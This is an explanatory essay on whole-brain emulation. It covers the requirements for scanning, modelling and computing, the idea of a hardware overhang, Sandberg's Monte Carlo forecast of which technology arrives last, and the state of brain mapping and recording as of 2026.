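# Hardware overhang and competition in the development of whole-brain emulation

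## What a brain emulation is and what building one requires

A whole-brain emulation (an emulation, for short) is software that reproduces the workings of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. Science fiction and some older writing call the idea "uploading". Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, a May 2026 article from the Allen Institute bioscience laboratory in Seattle, puts the first human emulation a few decades away.

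Much of the interest in brain emulation comes from what an emulation's owner could do with it. Copying an emulation of a skilled person would require only another computer to run it on, rather than the decades it takes to raise and train someone. If fast computers are already plentiful when the first emulation is built, its owner might run many copies at once, and rivals without their own scanning machines or brain models might need years to respond.

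### Emulation, simulation and artificial intelligence

The term "emulation" comes from computing, where an emulator is a program that lets one computer run software written for another by imitating the other machine's low-level functions. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) applied the term to brains in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical roadmap from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute that grew out of a 2007 workshop of neuroscientists, brain-scanning specialists and computing experts. Later work still uses the report's definitions, in which a simulation copies a system's outward results and an emulation also copies the internal causes that produce them, at some chosen level of detail.

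Sandberg and Bostrom also define simulation and emulation formally. Let x(t) be the state of a system at time t, and let a rule f turn that state and the inputs I into the next state, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)). A second system, with its own rule F, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first only if F is the same rule as f, allowing for a relabelling of the states. This definition is too strict for brains, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that two runs with minutely different starting points drift apart. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, under which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise. The emulation may then behave differently from the original, but only in ways the original could have behaved.

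*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well. But if it is asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent one, because a diary contains far too little information to reconstruct the writer's brain. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

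A simulation can also have as many neurons as a human brain without reproducing any particular person's brain. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, describes a 2024 project at Fudan University in China that simulated 86 billion neurons, about the human number, on 14,000 graphics processors. The team extrapolated the wiring from a magnetic resonance scan of one researcher's head, but the scan was far too coarse to show individual cells, so the detailed wiring was guesswork. Each simulated neuron had about 600 connections, a tenth to a fifth of the real figure. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a "species-generic" emulation, which behaves and learns as some human being might, from an individual one, which resembles its original more than any other brain and keeps most of the original's memories and skills. In what follows, "emulation" means the individual kind, since a generic one would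 have to learn a trade before it could do skilled work.

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Hanson (1994) argued that a mind could be reproduced without knowing how minds work. Hanson compared the task to porting a program, which means moving it to a new computer or programming language. A programmer who knows the old language can do this statement by statement, without understanding what the whole program is for. Hanson proposed treating the brain in the same way: learn how its small units (synapses, cells or clusters of cells) respond to their neighbours, record how they connect and what state each one is in, and let the computer work out the rest. Artificial intelligence, by contrast, means writing the program afresh. Hanson assumed this would be harder, an assumption that has held up less well than the comparison. Developers now train AI systems on data more than they write them,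 but the contrast still holds. Schons likens such systems to aeroplanes, which fly without copying the feathers and muscles of birds.

Sandberg and Bostrom defend much the same view. If coherent rhythms of firing matter for thought, and those rhythms arise from the properties of single neurons, then a correct model of the neurons will produce the rhythms even if the modellers don't know what the rhythms do. However, the comparison with porting software makes the neuroscientist's task look easier than it is, because a programmer has a complete manual for the old language and no such manual exists for neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that modellers need some understanding of function, both to decide which data matter and to recognise when a model has gone wrong.

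### Scanning, translation and computing power

The roadmap sets three requirements: scanning a brain, translating the scan into a model that a computer can run, and having enough computing power to run it.

According to the roadmap, scanning will probably destroy the brain. Technicians would fix the tissue chemically, cut it into very thin slices and photograph each slice under a microscope. The thinnest nerve fibres are 50 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) wide or less, and the workshop's consensus was that the images must resolve blocks of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. The images must cover the whole brain and be aligned so that each fibre can be traced from one piece of tissue to the next. The amount of data is also a problem. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human brain imaged at 10 nanometres in every direction would fill 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes.

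Translation begins with software that corrects distortions in the images, fills in damaged patches and traces every fibre from slice to slice. The software must then identify each cell's type, find the synapses (the junctions where one neuron acts on another) and estimate their strength. This information goes into equations that describe how each kind of part behaves, and these make up the brain model. Inferring function from structure is difficult because an image of a synapse does not directly show what the synapse does. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment on mouse cortex in which a synapse's size reliably predicted its strength, but they still regard the general problem as unsolved. For that reason, they list recording activity in living brains as a separate core capability, alongside mapping the structure and running the model.

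The third requirement, computing power, covers memory to hold the state of the model, processors to update it and fast links between the processors. An emulation also needs a real or virtual body and an environment to act in, because people deprived of sensation or movement develop mental deficits within days. Sandberg and Bostrom expected this to add little to the computing power required. They estimated that a convincing virtual environment would take several hundred trillion operations per second, a tiny fraction of their estimates for the brain.

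### How much detail is enough

Those figures depend almost entirely on how much biological detail the model must include. The roadmap distinguishes eleven levels of detail, from models that treat whole brain functions as modules to models of quantum effects within molecules. The levels in between cover populations of neurons, then single neurons, then the electrical behaviour of parts of neurons, and then the chemistry inside the cell. The table gives the roadmap's 2008 estimates for three of these levels, each for one human brain running at its natural speed.

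| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second | Memory (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4: spiking neural network | When each neuron fires, and the state of each connection | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 |
| 5: electrophysiology | The above, plus currents, voltages and ion channels in small compartments of each cell | 10²² | 10,000 |
| 10: single molecules | The position and motion of every molecule | 10⁴³ | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ |

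Going from level 4 to level 5 multiplies the processing required by ten thousand but hardly changes the memory. Going from level 5 to level 10 multiplies the processing by another 10²¹. The figure for level 10, which simulates individual molecules, is the product of 10²⁵ molecules, a thousand operations per molecule at each time step, and 10¹⁵ time steps per second. The American supercomputer El Capitan performs about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, so by the roadmap's estimates it could just about run one level 4 emulation. Level 5 would take several thousand such machines, and level 10 is beyond any computer now imaginable. These estimates are rough even on the roadmap's own assumptions, since the entries behind the level 4 figure of 10¹⁸ multiply to 10¹⁹ if the computer updates every connection at every step.

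Simulating a single neuron in more detail takes more operations. The simplest model of a spiking neuron, known as leaky integrate-and-fire, keeps a running total of incoming current that slowly leaks away. When the total crosses a threshold, the neuron fires and the total resets. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, this takes between 4 and 40 operations per simulated millisecond. The Hodgkin–Huxley model follows the flow of sodium and potassium through the cell's membrane and reproduces the shape of the electrical pulse, which takes from a few hundred operations to well over a thousand. A modeller can also divide the cell into compartments, each of which requires its own set of operations.

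A more detailed model requires less understanding of how the brain works but more computing power. Physicists know the mechanics of molecules well, so a molecular model needs little theory but an enormous amount of hardware. A model built from brain regions would run on modest hardware, but no one knows what the regions compute. Proponents of emulation hope that the finer details stop mattering at some level between these two. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. Ordinary computers have it, because a program's behaviour depends on ones and zeros and not on the exact voltages that carry them. Turbulent fluids lack it, because small eddies affect large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible if brains also lack it.

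Nobody has settled where the cut-off lies for brains. An informal poll of interested experts at the 2007 workshop favoured levels 4 to 6, though two participants hoped for something coarser and two suspected that the first emulations might need elements of levels 8 or 9. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still describe the hardware requirement as radically uncertain and quote the roadmap's range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second without narrowing it. They work out two reference cases, one with integrate-and-fire neurons and one with five-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley neurons, and conclude that emulating a human brain in either case would need a very large cluster, but not one larger than the largest now built for AI. Neither case includes the lasting changes in synapses that store new memories, which is a serious omission if the emulation is meant to do a job.

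Sandberg and Bostrom add that the first emulations may need to simulate the brain in finer detail than later ones, and so need more computing power, because their makers will not yet know what they can safely leave out. The cost of running an emulation could therefore drop soon after the first success, even if computers do not improve.

### Copies, speed and subjective time

A brain stores its memories and skills in its physical structure, and nobody can transfer them to another brain. An emulation stores them as numbers in a computer's memory, and most of what makes emulations economically unusual follows from that. A computer can save an emulation by writing the numbers to storage, or pause it by no longer updating them. Loading the saved numbers into a second computer produces a second emulation with the same memories and habits, and the two begin to diverge as soon as their experiences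 differ. As Hanson pointed out, the second emulation needs neither an upbringing nor professional training.

The template is the scanned person, or the saved emulation, from which copies are made. Choosing a good one matters a great deal. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, imagines an operator who regularly saves an emulation's state, picks the state saved when it was most alert and productive, and starts a new copy from it for every short task, so that each copy in effect begins work rested. Most of the paper is about whether the copies would consent to being deleted afterwards.

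An emulation's speed is also adjustable, and its speed-up is how many times faster than a biological brain it runs. In *The Age of Em*, a book-length forecast of a society of emulations, Hanson (2016) calls an emulation with a speed-up of 1,000 a "kilo-em". The speed-up can also be less than one. The Fudan simulation ran at 1/120 of natural speed, so it took ten hours to simulate five minutes of brain activity. Subjective time is the time the emulation experiences, and equals calendar time multiplied by the speed-up.

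Suppose a project owns enough processors to run 100 emulations at human speed. In one calendar week, it can run 100 copies that each experience one week, or a single copy at 100 times human speed that experiences 100 weeks, nearly two years. Either way, the project gets 100 weeks of work. The single fast copy is better at work that has to happen in order, such as mastering a subject and then applying it. It also needs less memory. *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, a commentary on Hanson's project by the research group AI Impacts, explains that doubling an emulation's speed roughly doubles the computing power it needs but leaves its memory about the same, while adding a second copy doubles both.

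Hanson expects the cost of running an emulation to rise roughly in proportion to its speed, up to about a million times human speed. Faster emulations need their computers closer together. A signal on a fast nerve fibre crosses the brain in about a millisecond, and light covers 300 kilometres in that time, so Sandberg and Bostrom give 300 kilometres as the greatest distance between computers that share one emulation at human speed. By the same reasoning, the limit at 1,000 times human speed is 300 metres. Events in the outside world would not speed up, so an emulation running at 100 times human speed would wait more than eight subjective years for a one-month laboratory test unless it paused or slowed down.

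The first project to build a working emulation could copy it and speed it up as far as the project's hardware allowed. How strong this would make the project depends on how much computing capacity already exists beyond what one emulation needs (the hardware overhang), and on how long rivals would take to build their own scanner, brain model and emulation.

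## What a hardware overhang is and why a late breakthrough would make it large

In AI forecasting, *Hardware overhang*, an entry by AI Impacts, defines the term as a situation in which people can divert large quantities of existing hardware to a new system as soon as its software is ready. If the software is ready while hardware is still expensive, the first system costs a lot to run and such systems stay rare.

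The size of an overhang is a ratio:

H = A / R

R is the computing capacity that the first working emulation needs to run at human speed. A is the capacity its owner can use at that moment, and H is A divided by R. If H is 1, the owner can run only one emulation at human speed. If H is 1,000, the owner can run a thousand copies, or perhaps one copy a thousand times faster. If H is 0.1, the owner can run one emulation at a tenth of human speed. Processing and memory each have their own ratio, and the smaller ratio limits the number of copies.

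Present-day figures show how much the answer depends on R. In January 2026 the world's AI chips had the combined performance of more than 15 million Nvidia H100 processors, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at the low precision common in AI work, so the total was about 1.5 × 10²². If a spiking neural network (level 4 in the roadmap, at 10¹⁸ operations per second) were detailed enough to emulate a brain, those chips had enough processing power for 15,000 emulations. They had enough for only one or two if the model also had to follow currents and ion channels (level 5, at 10²²). Memory would limit the level 4 figure to 150, because each emulation needs 8,000 terabytes according to the roadmap, which would fill the fast memory of about 100,000 H100s at 80 gigabytes each.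 Real programs also run well below a chip's peak speed.

A is harder to estimate, because nobody controls the whole stock. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing. A project with 1% of the January 2026 total would have had enough processing power for 150 level 4 emulations, but enough memory for only one. It could rent more chips. Epoch AI reports that, as of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their computing from cloud companies, so very large rentals are possible. But an emulation project would have to outbid the customers already using those machines. A government might requisition the machines instead. At level 4, the same breakthrough could therefore mean an overhang of about 1 for a project with 1% of the world's AI chips, and of about 50 for a state that took control of a third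 of them.

### Price, new machines and better software

Three other quantities are easy to confuse with H. One is overshoot, a measure of price that Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, defines as the number of emulations that one million dollars can run when the first emulation arrives. Multiplying the overshoot by the value of the owner's hardware, in millions of dollars, gives H. If one emulation needs a billion dollars' worth of machines, the overshoot is 0.001, but a company with 100 billion dollars' worth of machines still has an H of 100. Running those hundred emulations would probably lose money, since according to Sandberg emulations begin to compete with human workers at around a million dollars each.

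A hardware overhang consists of computers that already exist when the breakthrough happens, so it excludes hardware that manufacturers build afterwards. A working emulation would bring in orders for more chips, including chips designed for emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom cite a study of climate modelling in which custom processors cut the cost of a computer 24- to 34-fold. But the new chips would take time to design and make.

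The last is any later gain in software efficiency, which lets the same machines run more emulations. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* uses the term for a situation in which new algorithms exploit existing computers far better than the old ones did. Its example is a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. Gains of that size are less likely for emulation, because a planning program only has to produce the right answer, by any method, while an emulation has to preserve the brain's internal workings at some level of detail. In the formula, R is the computing that the first working version needs. If programmers later cut that need tenfold, the owner can run ten times as many copies, whatever H was on the first day.

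### Shulman and Sandberg's argument

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010), a conference paper on AI, argues that a late breakthrough would come with a large overhang. Sandberg summarised it the day after the talk in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). "Singularity" here means a burst of very rapid progress that begins once AI systems reach human level.

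Shulman and Sandberg began from an older argument by Hans Moravec, Ray Solomonoff and Vernor Vinge. The argument was that inexpensive computers would exceed the processing power of the human brain within several decades, and that programmers would probably write human-level AI within two decades after that, so it would probably arrive before 2060. Critics usually attack the second step, because people could have fast enough computers without knowing how to program human-level AI. Shulman and Sandberg examined what each side should expect to happen after the first human-level AI is built.

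The overhang argument starts from the premise that extra hardware makes a working system more powerful, because its owner can run it faster, run more copies or make it larger. For emulations, only the first two options are reasonably certain, because nobody knows how to enlarge a brain and keep it working.

Now suppose hardware is the limit, so researchers know how to build the system but are waiting for a computer big enough to run it. They will build the first one as soon as they can afford to, on a machine comparable to the largest of its day. That machine will have little room for a second copy, so the number of copies can grow only as fast as manufacturers make more computers and lower their prices.

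Suppose instead that insight is the limit. Sandberg's post calls this a serial bottleneck, meaning that the steps have to happen in order no matter how many people work on them. In its example, ten thousand people working for one year probably cannot match a thousand people working for ten. Researchers also have to wait for one experiment's results before they can design the next. Meanwhile, hardware keeps improving because, as Sandberg and Bostrom point out, the mass market for computers pays for it whether or not anyone is working on emulation. When the last insight arrives, computers are far more powerful than one emulation needs, so many copies can start work immediately.

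If insight is the limit, emulation comes later than the hardware alone would have allowed. Someone optimistic about software should therefore expect an early and gradual transition, while a pessimist should expect a late and abrupt one. *Why early singularities are softer* concludes by suggesting that a late but smooth transition is hard to defend.

Sandberg argued that insight was the limit, citing as evidence that machines had not become correspondingly intelligent despite a billionfold growth in hardware since 1970 and twenty times as many people in computer science. That evidence is now much weaker for AI, where much of the progress since 2010 has come from training on far larger computers. This matters less for emulation, where the missing pieces are brain scans and models of neurons, which a bigger computer cannot supply by itself.

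The post briefly extends the argument to emulations. An emulation requires good enough computing, scanning and brain models, so the labels "hardware" and "software" don't quite fit. The size of the overhang depends on which of the three becomes good enough last. If computing is last, the first emulation will use nearly all the capacity its makers can get. If scanning or brain models are last, computers will keep improving in the meantime. Scanning needs its own machines, but it counts as software here because a lack of suitable microscopes would delay the first emulation without slowing the growth of computing. Sandberg hoped computing would be last, so he favoured early work on scanning and neuroscience.

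### From years of delay to numbers of copies

The size of the overhang follows from the length of the wait. Say a project can first afford enough computing for one emulation at human speed in year 0, but scanning or brain models take another D years. If the computing that a dollar buys doubles every T years, and neither the budget nor the emulation's needs change, then

H = 2^(D/T)

With a doubling every two years, a 10-year delay gives five doublings, or a 32-fold overhang. A 20-year delay gives an overhang of about 1,000-fold, and a 30-year delay about 33,000-fold.

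The two-year doubling time is an assumption, but it is close to recent experience. Epoch AI estimates that the performance of AI chips per dollar has grown by about 49% a year (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%), or doubled roughly every 21 months. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, but performs about 200 times as well. The estimates in the 2008 roadmap imply a doubling every 1.1 to 1.9 years. The table compares the two-year assumption with Epoch AI's central estimate and with a pace half as fast.

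| Delay after computing suffices | Doubling every 4 years | Doubling every 2 years | Growth of 49% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 6 | 32 | 54 |
| 20 years | 32 | 1,000 | 2,900 |
| 30 years | 180 | 33,000 | 160,000 |

The fastest and slowest columns differ by a factor of nearly 900 after 30 years, so no particular number deserves much weight.

The calculation also holds the budget constant, but budgets have grown very fast lately. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the AI chips added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and the record for the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Better value for money accounts for a factor of only about 1.5 a year in the growth of chip capacity, and buying more chips accounts for the remaining factor of roughly 1.7. Ten years at that rate would multiply spending by nearly 180,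 so it cannot last. But even a few such years during the wait would leave a larger overhang than the table shows.

### Would computing really run so far ahead?

Plentiful hardware might speed up the missing science. Neuroscientists could use cheap computing to trace nerve fibres through images, fit models to recordings and try out many levels of detail. Because the overhang grows exponentially with the delay, even a modest saving of time would shrink it considerably. If cheaper computing cut a 20-year wait to 14 years, an overhang that doubled every two years would fall from about 1,000-fold to 128-fold.

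How much time it would save depends on what the scientists are short of. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a companion to the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, identifies the main barrier as a shortage of good experimental data, rather than of hardware or algorithms. It estimates that scientists' capacity to collect such data has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. At Epoch AI's rate, the computing a dollar buys grows more than fiftyfold per decade. Faster computers help to process recordings and images, but people still have to prepare the tissue and run the microscopes. At these rates, the gap between computing and data collection widens each decade. If data is the main barrier to emulation, I see little reason to expect cheap hardware alone to close that gap.

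More computing power can also make up for some of the missing knowledge, since a more detailed model needs less theory. The roadmap estimates that adding the cell's chemistry (level 6) raises the processing requirement a thousandfold, from 10²² to 10²⁵ operations per second. If modellers are still stuck on level 5 twenty years after computers became fast enough for it, computers will have improved a thousandfold and be fast enough for level 6. A project might then succeed by simulating chemistry that it doesn't know how to simplify. The first emulation would use all the available hardware, and H would be about 1. If its makers later learned which chemistry they could leave out, better software would make room for a thousand times as many copies, but only some time after the breakthrough. Scanning is a further obstacle to this route, because electron microscopes reveal little about a cell's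 chemical state.

Hardware progress may also slow down. With a doubling every four years, a 20-year wait gives only a 32-fold overhang. If improvement stopped just as computers became good enough, a wait of any length would add nothing to the overhang.

### Miller's rented computer

Somebody might also pay for an emulation long before it makes economic sense. In 2008 the economist James Miller argued that firms and rich individuals would accept a large loss for the prestige of being first. He imagined a group that has $300 million to spend on hardware and goes ahead as soon as that sum is enough. The group needs only about a thousand hours of running time, not necessarily consecutive, to prove that its emulation works, so it would do better to rent machines when demand is low than to buy a computer. Renting could give it the use of roughly $3 billion worth of hardware for those thousand hours.

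The sum implies that renting a machine for an hour costs a ten-thousandth of its price, or three dollars for a chip that sells for 30,000 dollars. Miller also guessed that the first emulation would be slow, perhaps taking ten seconds to do one second of thinking. On those figures, it would live through 100 subjective hours, about four days, before the money ran out. Running it at human speed would take hardware worth 30 billion dollars, and H is only 0.1 even with the rented machines.

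Such an emulation would be a scientific sensation but almost useless as a worker. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, the price of hardware to run one emulation at human speed would take about 30 years to fall from $30 billion to $1 million. Software that needed a thousandth of the computing power would remove 20 of those years. Miller expected people to see the change coming years before emulations dominated the economy, and thought governments might start an arms race in the meantime.

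Heavy spending brings the first emulation forward only if computing is the last bottleneck. In the roadmap, raising the computing budget from a million to a billion dollars brings the dates forward by 11 to 19 years. But without a working brain model, 3 billion dollars' worth of rented machines can't run an emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom expect extra money to expand scanning and computing fairly easily, but to help less with gaps in neuroscience. A rich project held up by neuroscience would have a larger overhang than a poor one, because it could have afforded enough computing years earlier.

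### Late but gradual arrivals

A late arrival can still be gradual if insufficient computing power causes the delay. On the roadmap's more cautious trend, a million dollars does not buy enough processing for a level 6 emulation until 2087. In one version of Sandberg's 2014 simulation, where hardware improves slowly, the median arrival date is 2115, computing is generally the last bottleneck, and overshoots are mostly mild. The 2010 claim therefore depends on the assumption, which Moravec and the others shared, that sufficient hardware will be cheap by about the middle of the century.

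Part of the argument still holds, whether the breakthrough comes early or late. If computing becomes good enough long before scanning or brain models do, and keeps improving during the wait, the first emulation's owner will have room for many copies. If level 4 detail had proved sufficient and someone had completed a brain model in January 2026, the world's AI chips could already have held about 150 emulations. If level 5 had been necessary, the same breakthrough would have left almost every owner with a single emulation running slower than a human brain.

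## Whether computing, scanning or brain models will come last

The order in which computing, scanning and brain models become good enough sets the size of the overhang. It also affects how much warning outsiders get and how many people the first project can choose from when it picks a template. Hanson (2009), in *The economics of brain emulations*, complains that technologists foresee particular machines in some detail but rely on amateur intuition about their social effects. This makes the order of arrival easy to neglect, since it looks like a matter for engineers.

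### What each order would mean

If computing comes last, laboratories will be able to scan a brain and turn the scan into a working model before anyone can afford a computer big enough to run a human one. They will emulate a fly, then a mouse, then perhaps a monkey. Observers will be able to estimate from the falling price of computers roughly when a human will be next, so Sandberg expects plenty of warning in this case. At first, even the richest project will have hardware for little more than one human emulation. It may have many human scans to choose from, because its scanners will have been ready for years, but the number is hard to guess. Scanning destroys the brain, and until the first human emulation runs, nobody can promise volunteers that their scans will ever be successfully emulated, so most of the early scans would probably be of people who had already died.

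If brain models come last, emulation may arrive with almost no warning. In this scenario, computers are cheap and the scanners work, but the models do not behave like the animals they came from until somebody finds a missing rule. Sandberg points out that this could happen after so long without visible progress that society at large has stopped watching the field. The overhang could be enormous. Old scans might be usable within days, provided they recorded whatever the new rule depends on. A laboratory that had scanned a thousand brains without staining for a receptor that turned out to matter would have to start again with other brains.

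If scanning came last, outsiders could follow progress more easily. Imaging a whole human brain takes a factory full of microscopes, and they would probably notice one being built. They would also have seen emulations of small animals. But computers would have kept improving during the delay, so the hardware overhang could be as large as if brain models came last. The first project would also have very few scanned brains, which in Sandberg's account might serve as templates for many emulations.

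Hanson (2012), in the conference talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, expects most emulations to descend from a few hundred people, because firms will pick the smartest, most conscientious and most adaptable workers out of billions. A project that has scanned only five volunteers cannot be this selective, so its first thousand workers would all be copies of whoever was available. This shortage of scans may not last, though. A commenter on Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *Computing cost floor soon* expects people to make enough destructive scans to fill an economy of emulations.

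Like Sandberg, Hanson seems to prefer that computing come last. *OpenWorm and differential technological development*, a 2014 online discussion about whether to fund a simulated worm, attributes to Hanson the view that money should go into cell models, ideally at the expense of faster computers. One participant explains that the faster cell simulation advances, the weaker the computers it will first run on.

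### Sandberg's simulation

Sandberg's 2014 paper uses a Monte Carlo method to estimate the probability of each of the three orders. A computer draws a random value for every uncertain quantity, calculates when emulation would arrive, and repeats this 100,000 times.

Each run first draws the level of detail an emulation needs from a bell curve centred on detailed electrophysiology, close to level 5 in the roadmap, with a variance of one level. This level determines how many operations per second the emulation requires. Sandberg left out memory because he assumed that computers would have enough of it many years before they had enough processing power. The run then draws a hardware budget between a million and a billion dollars on a logarithmic scale, so a budget between one and ten million is as likely as one between a hundred million and a billion.

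The next input is the future price of computing. For each run, Sandberg drew a random sample from the historical data that Koh and Magee published in 2006 and fitted an S-shaped curve to it, which grows exponentially at first and later levels off. The hardware date is the year in which the chosen budget buys the chosen amount of processing. The curves diverge so much that the 90% range for computing per dollar in 2100 runs from 1.3 × 10⁹ to 3.0 × 10⁴⁶ million instructions per second.

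Scanning and brain models start on the same date, somewhere in the thirty years after the paper. The time scanning then takes is drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 10 years and a standard deviation of 10, with negative results made positive. Sandberg regarded scanning as basically engineering, comparable to sequencing the human genome. The standard deviation for brain models is 30 years, because Sandberg saw no good way to forecast them. Researchers won't know what kind of problem they face, or which past projects resemble it, until they have solved much of it. Emulation arrives once computing, scanning and brain models are all ready.

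In the runs where emulation arrives, the median arrival date is 2064. A quarter of arrivals come before 2053 and a quarter after 2080, and only 2.4% come before 2040. Computing comes last in 56% of cases, brain models in 35% and scanning in 8%. The figure for scanning is low mostly because of the inputs, which start scanning on the same day as brain models and usually give it a shorter delay.

The overshoot, the number of emulations that a million dollars can run on arrival, varies far more than the dates. If computing comes last, the overshoot must lie between 0.001 and 1, where the lower limit represents a project that needed its whole billion dollars to run one emulation. If scanning or brain models come last, there is no such ceiling. The most densely clustered half of the runs stays below 1,000, but the top quarter starts at several billion and the top tenth at 10¹⁶, which is more than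 a million emulations for every person alive. Such cases occur when the brain is unexpectedly simple and the breakthrough comes after decades of hardware growth. Sandberg was unsure how plausible these cases are.

These numbers also exclude the cost of electricity. Sandberg estimated the power requirement by extending the historical trend in the energy efficiency of computers. Most runs needed much more power per emulation than a living brain uses, and some needed more than the world's electricity production. Limited power would reduce the usable overhang, because an owner with chips for ten thousand emulations but power for a hundred can run only a hundred. The problem is worst if emulation arrives early and computing is the last technology to be ready. If brain models come last and the breakthrough is late, the same efficiency trend would already have made emulations very cheap to power.

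### How much depends on the hardware curve

Sandberg also ran the model with older price data, published by William Nordhaus in 2001, and with a plain exponential instead of the S-curve.

| Price of computing | Median arrival | Middle half of arrivals | Runs with no arrival | Computing last | Brain models last | Scanning last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve, Koh and Magee data | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 20% | 56% | 35% | 8% |
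| S-curve, Nordhaus data | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 51% | 32% | 51% | 17% |
| Plain exponential | 2115 | 2101–2129 | – | Usually | Seldom | Seldom |

If runs in which emulation never arrives because hardware levels off too early are counted as cases where computing was the obstacle, computing is the obstacle in about 65% of all runs with the first data set and 67% with the Nordhaus data. Half of the Nordhaus runs end without emulation, so computing is a permanent barrier more often with the Nordhaus data than with the first data set. Among only the runs in which emulation arrives, computing comes last in 56% with the first data set and 32% with the Nordhaus data.

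*Computing cost floor soon* objects to the S-curve. In the version of the model it discusses, the price of computing approaches a permanent floor by about 2040, and the money available to a project never grows either. For a very long time afterwards, it would be cheaper to grow a mind in a womb than to run one on a factory-made machine. The post calls this "crazy implausible", and the objection is good as far as it goes, because physical limits on chips do not set a minimum price.

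However, removing the floor makes emulation arrive later. A single exponential fitted to the whole history of computing follows the slow long-run trend and misses the faster growth after 2000. In most runs, hardware then takes until the next century to catch up, and overshoots are mild. A steeper exponential would have had the opposite effect. Epoch AI's recent estimate of 49% a year for AI chips suggests that the steeper curve is more accurate for now, though nobody knows how long that rate will last.

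Sandberg warned that the model does little more than combine his own guesses. Some of those guesses look odd today. A billion dollars was a generous upper limit for a computing budget in 2014, but AI companies now spend many times that on a single data centre. The model also leaves out feedback between scanning and neuroscience, although better scans should produce better brain models. It covers only three technologies. *Will We Hit a Wall?*, a 2013 paper on forecasting emulation, argues that most forecasts consider a fraction of the technologies involved, so a slow one may go unnoticed until it holds up everything else. The supply of antibodies for staining tissue could be one example.

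### Brain maps, recordings and models in 2026

The guesses can now be checked against twelve years of evidence. The fullest survey is *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* by Zanichelli and colleagues. Schons, who led the project and has since added estimates of cost and timing, says it took over 3,500 hours of research and involved discussions with more than 50 researchers.

The largest complete connectomes (maps of a nervous system's neurons and their connections) are of fruit flies, whose brains have about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many. Schons counts complete maps of ten worms and two flies. Researchers have also imaged large pieces of tissue from ten other species, but most of those images still need proofreading before anyone can build a model from them.

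Proofreading has been the most expensive step. The software that traces fibres through the images sometimes splits one neuron into several pieces or joins two neurons into one, and people have to find and correct the mistakes. This takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and can take 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is much bigger and more branched. The first worm map, from 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron. Recent work on small animals costs about $100 per neuron, but in rodents proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron. To map a whole brain for around a billion dollars, researchers would need to cut the total cost to $10 per neuron for a mouse and one cent per neuron for a human.

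A 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that mapping the 70 million neurons of a mouse brain would take up to 17 years. Twenty electron microscopes would have to run continuously for five years. Imaging would cost $200–300 million, and proofreading another $7–21 billion.

Those figures are already out of date. In May 2025 Google Research released PATHFINDER, a program that has learned from thousands of finished reconstructions what real neurons look like and automatically rejects implausible joins. According to Schons, it reduces human proofreading about 80-fold, which would lower the proofreading cost in the Wellcome estimate to roughly $90–260 million. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, is working on the same problem by giving each neuron its own combination of proteins, which shows up under the microscope as a distinct colour. Expansion microscopy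 swells the tissue up to twenty times its size, so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve synapses and show which molecules are present. Schons now thinks a mouse map is possible in about five years for $100 million.

Mapping a human brain would be a far larger task. At 40 hours per neuron, proofreading 86 billion neurons would take about 1.7 billion working years, and an 80-fold saving would still leave more than 20 million. Software would have to do nearly all of this work, which many experts expect fairly soon, but the brain would still have to be imaged. The Wellcome plan would take 100 microscope-years to image a brain of about half a cubic centimetre. A human brain has around 2,400 times the volume, so at the same rate it would occupy 24,000 microscopes for ten years. Schons extrapolates from current prices to about $100 billion for the first human map and tens of billions for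 each one after that. At those prices, even a government would scan very few people. Given these numbers, both Sandberg's ten-year average for scanning and an 8% chance that scanning comes last look optimistic.

Recording the activity of living brains is further behind. The Allen Institute reports that researchers can record tens of thousands to millions of neurons at once in small animals, about 100 times more than 25 years ago. According to Schons, the best optical methods record a million cells about 20 times a second, or 20 million readings a second. Sampling every human neuron 200 times a second would take 17.2 trillion readings a second. The companion to the 2025 report estimates that recording capacity has grown fivefold per decade since the 1980s. At that rate, closing the gap would take about 85 years.

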